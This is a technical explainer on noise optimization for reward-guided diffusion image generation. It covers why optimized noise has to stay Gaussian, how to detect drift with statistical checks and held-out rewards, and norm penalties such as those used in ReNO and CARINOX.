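# Keeping optimized noise Gaussian in reward-guided image generation

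## How noise optimization works and why the noise must stay Gaussian

Noise optimization steers an image generator without retraining it. Many image generators are diffusion models or closely related flow models, which are neural networks that turn a list of random numbers and a text prompt into a picture. If the prompt is fixed and the sampling procedure adds no further randomness, the starting numbers determine the picture. Noise optimization searches for starting numbers whose picture scores higher on an automatic measure, called the reward. The numbers are initially drawn from a Gaussian (normal) distribution, the only kind of noise the network was trained on, but nothing in a search for reward alone keeps them looking like such a draw.

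### From noise to image

A diffusion model is trained on mixtures of real images and Gaussian noise, xₜ = αₜx₀ + σₜε, where x₀ is the image, ε is the noise and t is a time index. As t grows, αₜ shrinks and σₜ increases, so at the largest t the mixture is almost pure noise. The network receives xₜ and predicts ε. Its training loss is the squared error of that prediction, averaged over images, times and noise samples. Flow models usually predict a velocity instead, which carries the same information.

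Generation runs in the opposite direction, starting from pure noise. At each step, the network predicts the noise in the current mixture. The sampler removes that noise to get a rough clean image, then mixes the rough image with the predicted noise again at a slightly lower noise level. *StressDream* (Seo, Veer et al., 2026), which applies noise optimization to video models for robotics, points out that this makes the result a deterministic and differentiable function of the initial noise. If M is this function and z is the noise vector, the image is M(z).

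Most of these models work on a compressed version of the image, the latent, which a separate decoder turns into pixels at the end. Seo and colleagues describe Stable Video Diffusion's latent as having four channels and one eighth of the frame's height and width. With this layout, a single 512 × 512 pixel image needs 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 random numbers, and a 1024 × 1024 image needs 65,536. This count is the dimension d of the noise vector.

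### Climbing the reward

Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, write the task as

max over z of r(M(z)),

where r is the reward and the search starts from a Gaussian draw. If the reward is differentiable, the simplest update rule is gradient ascent:

z_new = z_old + η · ∇r(M(z_old)).

The gradient ∇ is taken with respect to z, and η is the step size. The program computes the gradient by working backwards from the score through the decoder and the network to the noise, which shows how a small change in each of the d numbers would alter the score. In practice, an adaptive optimizer such as Adam often replaces the plain gradient step.

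Tang and colleagues also prove that the reward improves when r(M(z)) is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most L times the distance z moves. Any step size below 2/L then raises the expected reward at every step until the gradient vanishes. However, the theorem covers only the reward. The Gaussian distribution only supplies the starting point, so the guarantee holds even if z moves to values that are unlikely under that distribution.

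Some samplers add fresh Gaussian noise at every step, and this noise can be optimized too. This is called SDE sampling, and deterministic sampling is called ODE sampling, after stochastic and ordinary differential equations. With T steps, the search covers about T·d numbers instead of d, which is over 800,000 for 50 steps and d = 16,384. Tang and colleagues found that the reward rose faster this way. They also argue that the best attainable reward cannot be lower, because some choice of added vectors reproduces the deterministic path. This argument is sound for unconstrained noise, but it does not extend to the case where all of the noise must stay Gaussian, because those vectors are scaled-down copies of the network's noise prediction and are too short to be typical Gaussian draws.

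The number of steps also affects how hard the gradient is to compute. Backpropagating through 50 network passes takes a lot of memory or recomputation, and the gradient can explode or vanish. Distillation avoids this by training a second network to do in one or a few passes what the original does in many. *ReNO* (Eyring, Karthik and colleagues, 2024) optimizes the initial noise of one-step generators distilled this way, including SD-Turbo and SDXL-Turbo. It reports 20 to 50 seconds per image, against 10 to 40 minutes for earlier methods that worked through many steps. The gap is not always that wide, since Tang and colleagues needed about three to five minutes with a 50-step sampler on one data-centre GPU. *Gradient Preconditioning for Efficient and Reliable Reward-Guided Generation* (Hwang and Sung, 2026) stresses that one-step generators also let each reward evaluation use a finished image.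 With a multi-step model, one must either complete all the steps or score an unreliable estimate of the final image.

Some rewards have no usable gradient. A count of objects in the image, for example, changes in jumps. For such rewards, Chang and Ye (2026), in *Manifold-Constrained Initial Noise Optimization for Efficient Generative Model Alignment*, score randomly perturbed copies of the noise and estimate a search direction, giving the most weight to the perturbations that score best. Small perturbations would often leave the count unchanged and give no direction, so the method starts with large ones, which range widely over the Gaussian distribution, and shrinks them as the search goes on. *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) avoids the per-image search by training a model once to output a correction to the noise.

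### The rewards

A handful of scores recur throughout this literature. For scale, the last column of the table lists the averages that Chang, Lascheit and colleagues report in *What Is It Like to Be a Noise?* for SDXL-Turbo images of animals before any optimization.

| Reward | What it measures | Unoptimized average |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | Match between image and prompt, according to CLIP, a network trained to pair pictures with texts | 25.0 |
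| Aesthetic Score | Predicted visual appeal of the image, whatever the prompt (the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor V2) | 5.44 |
| HPSv2 | Predicted human preference for the image given the prompt; built on CLIP | 0.292 |
| PickScore | Also predicted human preference given the prompt and built on CLIP, but trained on a different collection of human choices | 22.5 |
| ImageReward | Predicted human preference given the prompt; built on BLIP, another image-and-text network | 0.82 |
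| Brightness | Mean pixel value | 0.504 (prompts asking for white animals) |
| Darkness | Brightness with the sign reversed | −0.504 (same prompts) |

Any of these scores can be the optimization target or a held-out reward, which the optimizer never uses and which therefore serves as a check. Tang and colleagues, for example, optimized one of Aesthetic Score, HPSv2 and PickScore at a time and tracked the other two. These checks are not fully independent, because HPSv2 and PickScore share the same CLIP backbone. Brightness and darkness are crude rewards, but an experimenter can make them conflict with the prompt. If the experimenter maximizes brightness for "black duck", for example, anyone can see whether the duck is still black.

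### Mode, shell and typical set

Picturing Gaussian noise as a cloud that is thickest in the middle is accurate in one or two dimensions but badly misleading in 16,384 dimensions.

The probability density of a noise vector z is proportional to exp(−‖z‖²/2), so it depends only on the length ‖z‖ and is largest at the zero vector, the mode. The squared length of a random draw is the sum of the squares of d Gaussian numbers. Each square has mean 1 and variance 2, so the sum has mean d and standard deviation √(2d). The length itself is therefore about √d, with a standard deviation of about 1/√2, or 0.7, however large d is. This puts almost all draws in a thin layer far from the mode, called the Gaussian shell, whose radius is about 128 for d = 16,384 and 256 for d = 65,536.

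Draws almost never land near the mode, the zero vector, because the region around it has so little volume. The volume at distance r from zero grows in proportion to r to the power d − 1, and up to a distance of about √d this growth outweighs the fall in density. With d = 16,384, draws concentrate on the shell even though the density at zero is e⁸¹⁹² times higher. *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity* (2024) shows that the squared length differs from d by more than a fraction δ with probability at most 2·exp(−dδ²/8). At this dimension, fewer than three draws in a billion have a length outside the range from about 121 to 134. The probability of a length below 64, half the usual value, is at most about 1 in 10⁵⁰⁰.

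Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, illustrate the same fact with a Gaussian distribution centred on a plain gray image. The gray image has the highest density, but samples never resemble it because each one is the gray image plus full-strength noise.

Increasing the probability density of optimized noise, an obvious way to keep it plausible, shrinks it towards zero and away from the shell where Gaussian samples concentrate. Chang and colleagues show this by finding a vector close to a given x while adding the negative log-density as a penalty with weight λ. The solution is x/(1 + λ). Even λ = 0.1 would cut a length of 128 to about 116, more than sixteen standard deviations below the shell. A penalty on the length itself, with its optimum near √d, avoids this particular problem.

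Having the right length is still a weak condition. Chang and Ye build their method on the fact that a Gaussian vector splits into a length and a direction, with every direction equally likely. A vector whose 16,384 entries all equal 1 has a length of exactly 128, so it lies on the shell, but it is a flat field with no randomness. Sorting the entries of an ordinary Gaussian draw from smallest to largest also turns the static into a smooth ramp without changing its length or its histogram of values.

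The sorted vector has exactly the same density as the unsorted one, but vectors with so much order occupy such a tiny fraction of the shell that random sampling almost never produces one. The vectors that sampling does typically produce are called the "typical set", though authors differ in how strictly they define it. Nalisnick and colleagues use the information-theoretic definition, in which a vector is typical if its negative log-density is close to the average over all draws. For a single Gaussian vector, this means that |d − ‖z‖²|/2 is small, so any vector in the shell counts as typical, including the sorted one. Work on noise optimization generally needs the stricter definition used from here on, in which the typical set contains the vectors whose statistics match those of an ordinary draw. In addition to the right length, Seo and colleagues require that entries be uncorrelated and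 that every spatial frequency carry about equal power, the property that makes noise "white".

The stricter sense doesn't specify which statistics to include. Any finite list leaves some patterns unmeasured, and much of the difference between the methods is in which patterns they treat as important enough to check.

### Why other noise gives unreliable images

The noise must stay Gaussian mostly because of the training loss, which averages the network's error over Gaussian draws. Practically all of those draws lie in the typical set, so training reduces the error there but not elsewhere. Tang and colleagues identify this as a critical cause of failed images, because the network may make large approximation errors on noise from improbable regions, and the sampler carries those errors into the image. A more specific mechanism probably contributes too. During training, any visible pattern in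 the input came from an image, since the noise had none, so the network may treat a pattern that the optimizer adds to the noise as image content.

Seo and colleagues argue that if the optimized noise remains plausible as a Gaussian draw, the output still comes from the distribution the model learned, so the image needs no separate safeguard. Many methods therefore constrain the noise z rather than the image M(z). A common objective, which Hwang and Sung write out before proposing an alternative, is to maximize r(M(z)) − λ·L(z), where the regularizer L grows as z departs from Gaussian statistics and λ sets its weight.

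### Two kinds of reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when the reward rises without the improvement it is supposed to measure. Tang and colleagues distinguish two kinds, and whether Gaussian noise can be expected to fix the problem depends on the kind.

One kind of reward hacking comes from flaws in the reward. The optimizer finds images that exploit these flaws but are still hard to tell from the generator's ordinary output. The other kind, out-of-distribution reward hacking, comes from the generator, when the optimized image is no longer one that the pretrained model would produce. The clearest example is a toy experiment in which Tang and colleagues trained a small diffusion model on points in a ring and rewarded closeness to a spot outside it. After 1,000 gradient steps, every sample had left the ring. Their image example is the black duck, which had turned white after 50 steps of brightness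 optimization with Stable Diffusion v1.5. The model can draw white ducks, so this image is out of distribution only relative to the prompt.

Keeping the noise Gaussian helps prevent out-of-distribution images, but it does not correct flaws in the reward, which can overrate an image that the generator makes from ordinary noise. Eyring and colleagues expect images from a well-calibrated frozen generator not to show reward hacking as long as the noise stays close to its initial distribution. This is reasonable for out-of-distribution images but does not follow for reward flaws. They seem to recognize this, since they combine several reward models to avoid overfitting any one of them and stop after at most 50 steps, on the grounds that the true optimum would be an adversarial image.

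The two kinds of failure are hard to tell apart in a finished experiment. When Chang and colleagues optimized the Aesthetic Score on SDXL-Turbo for 200 steps without a regularizer, it rose from 5.44 to 7.98, but the CLIP score fell from 25.0 to 19.7 and ImageReward fell from 0.82 to −0.95. Something went wrong, and the scores alone don't show whether the reward or the generator was at fault, but the noise vector provides some of the missing evidence.

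## Recognizing noise that has drifted

Tang and colleagues made atypical noise by hand to see how it affects images from Stable Diffusion v1.5, using the prompt "black duck". An ordinary Gaussian draw produced a normal picture. The all-zero vector produced an image with nothing discernible in it, even though it has the highest density under the Gaussian. They then drew only a quarter of the numbers the model needs and used four copies of that sequence in a row, which also produced a poor image.

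The repeated vector is harder to recognize. Its four parts are identical, but its entries have about the right mean and variance. Its length is also near √d, though it varies twice as much as usual from draw to draw because only a quarter of the entries are independent. If each part fills one channel of a four-channel latent, every channel looks like perfect noise on its own, and only a comparison between channels reveals the repetition.

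Tang and colleagues also tracked drift as it developed in their toy experiment. The ring runs from radius 0.8 to 1.2, and the reward peaks outside it at (1.4, 1.4), about 2 units from the centre. Because they chose the ring, there is no doubt about which samples have left it. An indicator based on the noise's sample means and covariances was high for samples on the ring and near zero for those that had left it after 1,000 steps.

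Images have no such boundary, but the black duck gives a rough timeline. About 20 steps into the brightness run, the duck looked more blue than black, and the same indicator had dropped almost to zero. By step 50 the duck was white. The indicator would therefore have justified stopping less than halfway through, although in this case it gave little warning before the colour visibly changed. When Tang and colleagues optimized the Aesthetic Score for the same prompt, the indicator fell much less. They attribute this to the reward itself, which gives lower scores to abnormal images. That protection is limited, given how far the other scores fell when Chang and colleagues optimized the Aesthetic Score for 200 steps on SDXL-Turbo.

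### What the images look like

Researchers describe failed images in fairly similar terms. Chang and colleagues list over-saturated colours, splotches and unnatural textures. In *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models*, Hwang, Kim and Sung (2025) found cartoon-like artifacts when they optimized the Aesthetic Score without a regularizer, generating each image in one step with the text-to-image model FLUX.

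The prompt's subject can also disappear. *MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) shows an image for the prompt "generate an image of a fly" that has a high Aesthetic Score but contains no fly. With a reward for darkness, a picture that should have shown a white cat turned almost completely black. A reward for small JPEG files produced a nearly blank image.

None of these signs shows whether the generator or the reward caused the problem. The fly and the cat, for instance, came from Tang and colleagues' Direct Noise Optimization with a noise regularizer already applied.

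### Checks on the noise vector

Checking the noise takes far less time than optimizing it. Chang and colleagues timed a penalty on the mean and variance at 0.41 milliseconds per step, and one that also includes the power spectrum at 0.71 milliseconds. In Hwang and colleagues' work, a full optimization step took about 1.2 seconds.

The table lists the checks roughly by how much computation they need. The ranges follow from the Gaussian distribution for a latent of 4 × 64 × 64 numbers (d = 16,384), and each should contain about 99.7% of fresh draws.

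| Check | What to compute | Range for a fresh draw |
|---|---|---|
| Length | ‖z‖ | 125.9 to 130.1 |
| Mean | Average entry | −0.023 to 0.023 |
| Variance | Average squared distance from the mean | 0.967 to 1.033 |
| Distribution of values | Largest gap between the share of entries below a given value and the share that a Gaussian predicts | Below 0.014 |
| Neighbours | Average product of entries that are next to each other, horizontally or vertically | −0.017 to 0.017 |
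| Channels | Average product of entries at the same position in two channels | −0.047 to 0.047 |
| Power spectrum | Average power over a band of 512 independent frequencies | 0.87 to 1.13 |

The range for the length stays about 4 units wide whatever the dimension d. If each band keeps the same share of the frequencies, the other ranges narrow in proportion to 1/√d, so they are half as wide at d = 65,536 as at d = 16,384.

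Length and variance are nearly the same check, because the variance equals ‖z‖²/d when the mean is zero. Errors in either affect the image. *Diverse Text-to-Image Generation via Contrastive Noise Optimization* (2025) tried raising the variance of the initial noise, which takes little compute, to get more varied images, and found that larger increases made the images worse.

Neither check depends on the order of the entries, so a sorted draw passes both. It fails the neighbour check, with an average product close to 1 instead of 0. But the neighbour check compares only adjacent entries, so it can miss patterns that relate entries far apart.

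The power spectrum covers relations between entries at every distance. A Fourier transform rewrites the vector as a sum of waves, and the power of each wave is its squared magnitude, here divided by d. Hwang and colleagues prove that for Gaussian noise the magnitude follows the same known distribution at nearly every frequency, which means the power follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. Power therefore varies a lot between frequencies, and about 5% of them have a power above 3 even in perfect noise, so the table uses averages over bands. When Hwang and colleagues generated images with the prompt "A car", noise with the right distribution of values but the wrong spectrum gave a visibly degraded image, while noise that was right in both respects gave a clean one.

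Averaging power over a band can hide a fault. If the right half of every channel is a copy of the left half, every odd horizontal frequency has zero power and the even ones have twice the normal power, so a band with equal numbers of both still averages 1. In their supplement, Chang and colleagues compare the whole distribution of powers with the exponential one, which would expose the copy. They also check that the phases of the waves, meaning the positions of their crests, are evenly spread. To test the channels, they add up the four squared entries at each position. This sum has mean 4 and variance 8 in true noise, but if all four channels are identical, the variance rises to 32 while the mean stays at 4.

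Large, faint patterns are the easiest to overlook at full resolution. Chang and colleagues mixed the latent of a cake photograph half and half with noise and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence of its values from a Gaussian distribution. This divergence is zero when two distributions match. At full resolution, the mixture's divergence was 0.020, compared with 0.003 for true noise. They then averaged the entries in 2 × 2 blocks and doubled the result, which restores the variance of true noise to 1, and repeated the procedure. At a quarter of the resolution, the divergence was 1.288 for the mixture and 0.015 for true noise. Averaging cancels independent noise but keeps the structure that neighboring entries share, so the cake becomes more prominent at each stage.

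Applying all these checks will sometimes produce false alarms. With six pairs of channels and 16 frequency bands, there are 27 readings, and about one fresh draw in fifteen will have at least one out of range. It helps to record every reading before the first step and track how it changes. It is easy to calibrate the ranges by running a few hundred fresh draws through the same code. Chang and colleagues set their target zone this way, as the average for true noise plus or minus three standard deviations.

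They also warn that large step sizes can make an optimizer jump about at random. These jumps add noise, which can make a poor vector look more Gaussian and so overstate how well the method works. In their comparison of regularizers, they counted only runs that had settled, judged by how little the vector changed between the last two steps.

Noise can pass a check without being Gaussian, as Hwang and colleagues acknowledge of their own measure, and noise that fails a check can still produce a good image. Chang and colleagues found that ReNoise, an older regularizer, sometimes gave very good images even though its noise had an extremely uneven spectrum. They infer that diffusion models may tolerate departures from Gaussian noise at low spatial frequencies (broad, smooth patterns). This is plausible, but it rests on one regularizer's results, and the cake example shows that the remains of an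 image can also go unnoticed at low frequencies.

### A shift that barely changes the length

A small example shows why the length is not enough. Take a vector with d = 16,384, a length of 128 and a mean of zero, and add 0.05 to every entry. The squared length becomes

16,384 + 2 · 0.05 · (sum of the entries) + 0.05² · 16,384 = 16,384 + 0 + 40.96.

The new length is about 128.16. The length of a fresh draw has a standard deviation of about 0.7, so it has changed by less than a quarter of a standard deviation. But the mean has moved from 0 to 0.05. The mean of a fresh draw has a standard deviation of 1/√d = 1/128, or 0.0078, so this is a shift of 6.4 standard deviations. A fresh draw has a mean that far from zero about once in six billion tries.

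The two checks differ so much because the mean adds up the entries with their signs. The shifts all have the same sign and accumulate, while the random parts largely cancel. The neighbour check doesn't help here, since the average product rises by only 0.05² = 0.0025, less than half its standard deviation. The spectrum does help, because the power at frequency zero, which represents a constant offset, rises from 0 to about 41 for the whole vector, whereas fresh draws average 1.

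Adding 0.05 to every entry of z moves it a distance of 0.05 × 128 = 6.4, at right angles to z because z's mean is zero. Any other move of 6.4 at right angles changes the length by the same 0.16. In 16,384 dimensions, nearly every direction is close to a right angle with z, so unless the reward specifically favours longer or shorter noise, the optimizer would have to move z about 23 units, almost a fifth of its length, to push the length above its normal range.

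### Held-out rewards

The next check is to score the finished image with a reward model that isn't being optimized. This takes more compute, but it measures image quality more directly. Hwang and colleagues optimized the Aesthetic Score and scored their images with HPSv2 and ImageReward every 100 iterations. Without a regularizer, the Aesthetic Score kept rising while both held-out rewards steadily declined.

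That pattern signals hacking because a reward can be modelled as true quality plus an error, and the optimizer raises the sum but cannot separate the two. If a run lowers the true quality by 1 but increases the error by 3, the reward rises by 2, while a held-out reward without that error falls by 1. If the run had improved the picture instead, both rewards would have risen.

A held-out reward reveals the damage only if its errors differ from those of the optimized reward. If it has half of the same error, it changes by −1 + 1.5 = +0.5, and the run looks like a success. In this example, sharing more than a third of the error hides the damage. HPSv2 and PickScore share a CLIP backbone, so a texture that wrongly raises one score may well raise the other. When Hwang and colleagues optimized PickScore with a regularizer, HPSv2 and ImageReward also rose at first. That may have been real improvement,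 but the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be between unrelated measures.

Zhai and colleagues also point out that reward models are trained on ordinary images, and their scores become unreliable on images unlike those. Held-out rewards have the same weakness, so several can be wrong together on the images that need checking. In practice, larger failures still tend to lower the held-out scores. In the unregularized SDXL-Turbo run that raised the Aesthetic Score, HPSv2 fell from 0.292 to 0.209 and PickScore from 22.5 to 18.6, even though the two share a backbone. Shared errors are more likely to hide a moderate decline.

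Using different kinds of held-out measures is safer. For the brightness and darkness runs, Tang and colleagues used both the CLIP score and an image-text matching score from a multimodal language model. Both scores stayed higher with noise regularization.

The expected range of a held-out reward depends on the prompt, so theory doesn't provide one. It can be estimated by scoring perhaps twenty images made from fresh noise with the same prompt. A score well below that range is a bad sign, but it doesn't always mean the noise has drifted. If the optimized reward measures darkness and the prompt describes a white animal, even a flawless dark image may match the prompt less well.

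Comparing two methods requires more care, since the one that optimizes less will usually keep better held-out scores. *Explore or Converge?* (2026), which retrains the generator rather than optimizing its noise, trains every method until its Aesthetic Score approaches 6.0 and only then compares the other scores. Tang and colleagues made a similar comparison by eye, pairing images of almost the same brightness or darkness from regularized and unregularized runs. The animal was more likely to have the wrong colour in the unregularized images.

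### Inspection by eye

Looking at the images is the slowest check, but it doesn't depend on the reward models. The reference is again a set of images generated from fresh noise with the same prompt, which shows how much saturation, texture and variation is normal for the generator.

Zhai and colleagues ran a more formal version with 100 participants, who saw pairs of images in random order, one from MIRA and one from Direct Noise Optimization. Both methods had optimized the Aesthetic Score on Stable Diffusion v1.5. Participants preferred MIRA in 80.3% of comparisons, even though its images had lower Aesthetic Scores on average. The language model GPT-4o, asked to weigh realism and fit to the prompt as well as the reward, chose MIRA 80.0% of the time on the same kind of prompts. This close agreement comes from only one setting, and an automatic judge may miss certain kinds of flaws.

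Checking the image and the noise together is more informative than checking either alone. If the image has deteriorated and the noise statistics are far out of range, the generator is probably receiving input it did not learn to handle, and a tighter constraint on the noise is worth trying. If the image has deteriorated but all the statistics are normal, either the reward is the problem or the noise contains a pattern that none of the checks measures, so a stronger penalty on the same statistics is unlikely to help.

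## Controlling the length of the noise vector

The simplest constraints on the noise act only on its length, which affects image quality. Samuel, Ben-Ari and colleagues (2023), in *Norm-guided latent space exploration for text-to-image generation*, kept the direction of a noise vector fixed, varied its length and generated images with Stable Diffusion. Quality was best near a length of √d = 128. At shorter and longer lengths, a classifier recognized the subject less often and the Fréchet inception distance (FID) rose, meaning that the images were statistically less like real ones.

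### Why the plain likelihood fails

Maximizing the plain Gaussian likelihood shrinks the noise towards zero. The log-likelihood of z is −‖z‖²/2 plus a constant, so its gradient is −z. With weight w and step size η, each ascent step on this term alone multiplies z by 1 − ηw. If ηw = 0.01, fifty steps shrink a vector of length 128 to about 77.

Lowering w slows the shrinking but leaves the target length at zero. On the Gaussian shell, the inward gradient has size 128w, so the vector stays there only if the reward supplies an outward gradient of the same size.

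### Deriving the norm penalty

The norm penalty scores the length instead, using the chi distribution, which describes the lengths of Gaussian vectors. The chi density at length ℓ is the density of a single point, proportional to exp(−ℓ²/2), times the area of the sphere of radius ℓ, proportional to ℓ to the power d − 1. Its logarithm, without constants, is the norm penalty:

K(z) = (d − 1) log ‖z‖ − ‖z‖²/2.

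Although people call it a penalty, the optimizer maximizes K.

Chang and colleagues derive the same formula differently. They treat the single vector z as representing a distribution and compute that distribution's Kullback–Leibler divergence from a Gaussian. If the distribution is a single point at z, the result is the plain likelihood penalty. If it is uniform over the sphere through z, the result also depends on the logarithm of the sphere's area and equals −K plus a constant. This derivation also shows the formula's limitation, because spreading z over the sphere discards its direction.

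The first two derivatives with respect to the length ℓ are

K′(ℓ) = (d − 1)/ℓ − ℓ and K″(ℓ) = −(d − 1)/ℓ² − 1.

The first derivative of K is zero at ℓ = √(d − 1), which is 127.996 for d = 16,384. The second derivative at that point is −2 in any dimension, so near its peak K falls by about the square of the error in length. The log-density of a Gaussian with variance 1/2 has the same shape, which agrees with the standard deviation of 0.7 for the length of freshly drawn noise vectors.

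The gradient with respect to the whole vector is

∇K(z) = ((d − 1)/‖z‖² − 1) · z.

This is always a multiple of z. It can lengthen or shorten the vector, but it can't change the pattern of the entries.

The curvature of K determines how far the reward can move the length from K's peak. If the objective is r(M(z)) + w·K(z) and the reward rises at a constant rate g per unit of length, the vector settles where the two gradients cancel, at a length about g/(2w) above the peak. With w = 0.01, a gradient of g = 0.02 adds one unit, or about 1.4 standard deviations of the length of a fresh draw. A gradient of 0.1 adds about 5 units, or seven standard deviations, and raising w to 0.1 would cut that to half a unit. An inward gradient of the same size shortens the vector by about the same amount.

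Reward gradients usually have only a small outward component. If a gradient of size G points in a direction unrelated to z, its component along z is typically about G/128. For G = 1 and w = 0.01, this shifts the length by only 0.4. The penalty matters more in long runs, because sideways steps also lengthen the vector. Moving 40 units at right angles to z raises its length from 128 to about 134. K then removes the extra 6 units of length but does not reverse the sideways movement.

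### Paths between seeds

Samuel and colleagues introduced this use of the chi distribution to blend images rather than to raise a reward. They recovered a noise vector, or seed, for each of several real photographs by inversion, which runs a deterministic sampler backwards. They then looked for a path of seeds between two photographs, or for a central seed that combined several.

Averaging seeds makes the noise vector too short. Two unrelated seeds of length 128 are almost perpendicular, so their midpoint has a length of about 90.5, and the average of 25 such seeds has a length of about 25.6. A common remedy is spherical interpolation, which follows an arc and keeps the length constant if both ends have the same length.

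Samuel and colleagues instead search for the path γ that minimizes

−∫ log P(‖γ(s)‖) ds,

where P is the chi density and the integral runs along the path. In practice, they represent the path as a chain of points, evaluate the density at the midpoint of each segment and multiply by the segment's length. An extra penalty keeps neighbouring points close together. The search starts from the straight line and uses Adam. To find a central seed, they optimize that seed and its paths to all the others together.

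The tests of these methods covered 50 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with 100 generated images per class. Each central seed combined 3 to 25 photographs.

| Method | Classifier accuracy | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Path: straight line | 0.0% | 50.59 |
| Path: spherical interpolation | 30.4% | 18.44 |
| Path: norm-guided | 51.6% | 6.78 |
| Centre: plain average | 0.0% | 54.88 |
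| Centre: average rescaled to the shell | 28.0% | 37.04 |
| Centre: computed on the sphere | 40.8% | 14.28 |
| Centre: norm-guided | 67.2% | 5.48 |

The straight line and the plain average confirm that a badly wrong length ruins the image. The other differences are harder to explain by length. Because −log P is about 0.57 everywhere on the shell, the path that minimizes the formula while staying there is the shortest one, the arc that spherical interpolation already follows. If the seeds begin on the shell, the chi density therefore gives almost no reason to expect the norm-guided path to do better. Some inverted seeds may lie off the shell, which would disadvantage spherical interpolation. Samuel and colleagues also acknowledge that their search may not reach the true optimum, so the paths they tested may differ from those that minimize the formula.

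If seeds are independent Gaussian draws, the average of n of them, multiplied by √n, is also exactly Gaussian. The poor images from the rescaled average therefore suggest that inverted seeds are not independent Gaussian draws. For example, suppose 2% of each seed's power comes from a pattern that all 25 seeds share. Averaging cancels most of the rest, so the pattern makes up 34% of the average's power. Rescaling the average to the correct length doesn't change that share.

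Bodin, Stere and colleagues (2024), in *Linear combinations of latents in generative models*, found direct evidence of this problem. They inverted 200 ImageNet photographs into seeds and tested whether each seed's entries followed a Gaussian distribution. Many seeds reproduced their photograph well but failed the test, and seeds interpolated between them often failed too. Interpolating only between seeds that passed the test and reproduced their photograph well avoided many of the poor images, even with ordinary spherical interpolation.

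### ReNO and CARINOX

In ReNO, Eyring and colleagues apply the penalty, previously used for blending images, to reward optimization. They add K to a weighted sum of scores from four reward models and optimize the total. *CARINOX* (Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues, 2025) uses the same penalty and weight, but optimizes several starting vectors and keeps the image with the highest combined reward.

| Setting | ReNO | CARINOX |
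|---|---|---|
| Weight of K | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Steps | 50 | 50 for each of 5 starting vectors |
| Learning rate | 5, or 10 for 1024 × 1024 images | 1 |
| Momentum | 0.9 (Nesterov) | None in the published update rule |
| Gradient clipping | Total gradient, including K, to a norm of 0.1 | Each reward's gradient to a norm of 0.01 |
| Rewards | CLIP score, HPSv2, ImageReward, PickScore | HPS, ImageReward and two scores based on questions about the image |

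A weight of 0.01 makes the penalty weak. An error of 10 units in length, about fourteen standard deviations, lowers the objective by roughly 1 point. ReNO gives ImageReward a weight of 1, and most images score between −2 and 2 on it, so a gain of one ImageReward point would offset that error. ReNO also returns the image with the highest reward from the whole run, regardless of K.

Clipping limits the step size but doesn't keep the noise near its starting point. ReNO's first step can move the vector by at most 0.5 units. Momentum can then increase the step size to 5 units, and if every gradient pointed the same way, 50 steps would move the vector about 205 units, more than the radius of the shell. In practice the gradients change direction, so the vector moves less far. Eyring and colleagues note that the final image still shares many details with the first.

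Eyring and colleagues varied the reward models and the number of steps but report no comparison with and without the penalty K, so its contribution to ReNO's results is unclear. In one demonstration, they maximized a single colour channel with HyperSDXL, a one-step generator. The car in the picture changed colour first and the background followed, but the image didn't collapse into solid red or blue. They attribute this to the generator's calibration and to the noise staying close to its original distribution. Without a matching run that omits K, the penalty's effect can't be distinguished from that of the small number of steps.

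CARINOX is even weaker evidence for the penalty, because its other settings leave K little to correct. Its four reward gradients each have a norm of at most 0.01, so their sum has a norm of at most 0.04. At a learning rate of 1, the published update rule can move the noise by no more than 2 units in 50 steps. A move of that size perpendicular to the vector lengthens it by less than 0.02. Even if the code used ReNO's momentum, the limit would be about 16 units, and a perpendicular move that long would add only one unit to the length. The main ablations vary the number of steps, the number of starting vectors and the rewards. Gains levelled off at about 50 steps and five starting vectors.

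### Fixing the length exactly

A stricter alternative is to rescale the vector after every step:

z ← √d · z/‖z‖.

Another option is to optimize an unconstrained vector u and give the generator z = √d · u/‖u‖. With both methods, the optimizer can change only the direction of z, and there is no weight to tune.

The two methods behave differently during optimization. In the second method, the gradient with respect to u is always perpendicular to u, so every plain gradient step makes u longer. A longer u has a smaller gradient and also turns less for a given movement, so the effective step size falls in proportion to 1/‖u‖². Resetting the length of u from time to time prevents this slowdown. In the first method, momentum can store an outward component, which rescaling has to undo at each step unless the program removes it from the stored momentum.

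The soft penalty permits three things that exact rescaling rules out. The first is the small natural variation in length between draws, which seems to have little value. When Bodin and colleagues rescaled ordinary draws to the single most likely length, Stable Diffusion and Stable Diffusion 3 still produced realistic images. Anyone who wants to keep the variation can rescale each vector to the length it had when drawn.

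The soft penalty also allows some error in length in exchange for a higher reward, up to an error of g/(2w), where the penalty and the reward balance. This could help if a slightly unusual length improves the image, but it also makes reward hacking possible.

Finally, the vector can pass through the interior of the sphere instead of moving around its surface. Even at a weight of 0.01, moving to the midpoint between two perpendicular vectors on the surface lowers the objective by about 16 points, far more than the rewards in ReNO could usually offset.

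If the only aim is to control the length, exact rescaling looks like the better default. Kasaei and colleagues choose the likelihood of the length over a fixed length, but their main ablations don't compare the two. The sphere-based results of Samuel and colleagues don't show which is better either, because they concern blending inverted seeds rather than optimizing newly sampled noise.

### The checkerboard

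Neither version can detect a pattern that has the right length. For example, if each channel of a 4 × 64 × 64 latent is a checkerboard of +1 and −1, the sum of squares is 16,384, so the length is exactly 128. The gradient of K is then −0.00006 times the vector, practically zero, and rescaling changes nothing. The checkerboard's length is so close to the peak of K that it scores higher than more than 99% of Gaussian draws.

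Its mean is 0 and its variance is 1, so the mean and variance checks don't detect it either. But the average product of neighbouring entries is −1, whereas a fresh draw should stay within 0.017 of zero. The distribution of values is also far from Gaussian, with a maximum gap of 0.34 against a limit of 0.014. All the power in each channel lies at a single frequency.

Bodin and colleagues tested a similar case on Stable Diffusion and Stable Diffusion 3. They gave every entry of the noise vector the same value and scaled the vector to the most likely length. Neither model produced a proper image.

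Chang and colleagues tried to repair structured noise using regularizers alone. Their starting vectors included checkerboards, encoded photographs and maps of reward gradients, mixed with varying amounts of Gaussian noise. They then generated images from the optimized vectors with Stable Diffusion 2.1, using the prompt "A photo of a corgi". Most regularizers gave good images at some learning rate, but the norm penalty did not. This is expected from its gradient, since ascent on K alone can only change the contrast of the starting pattern.

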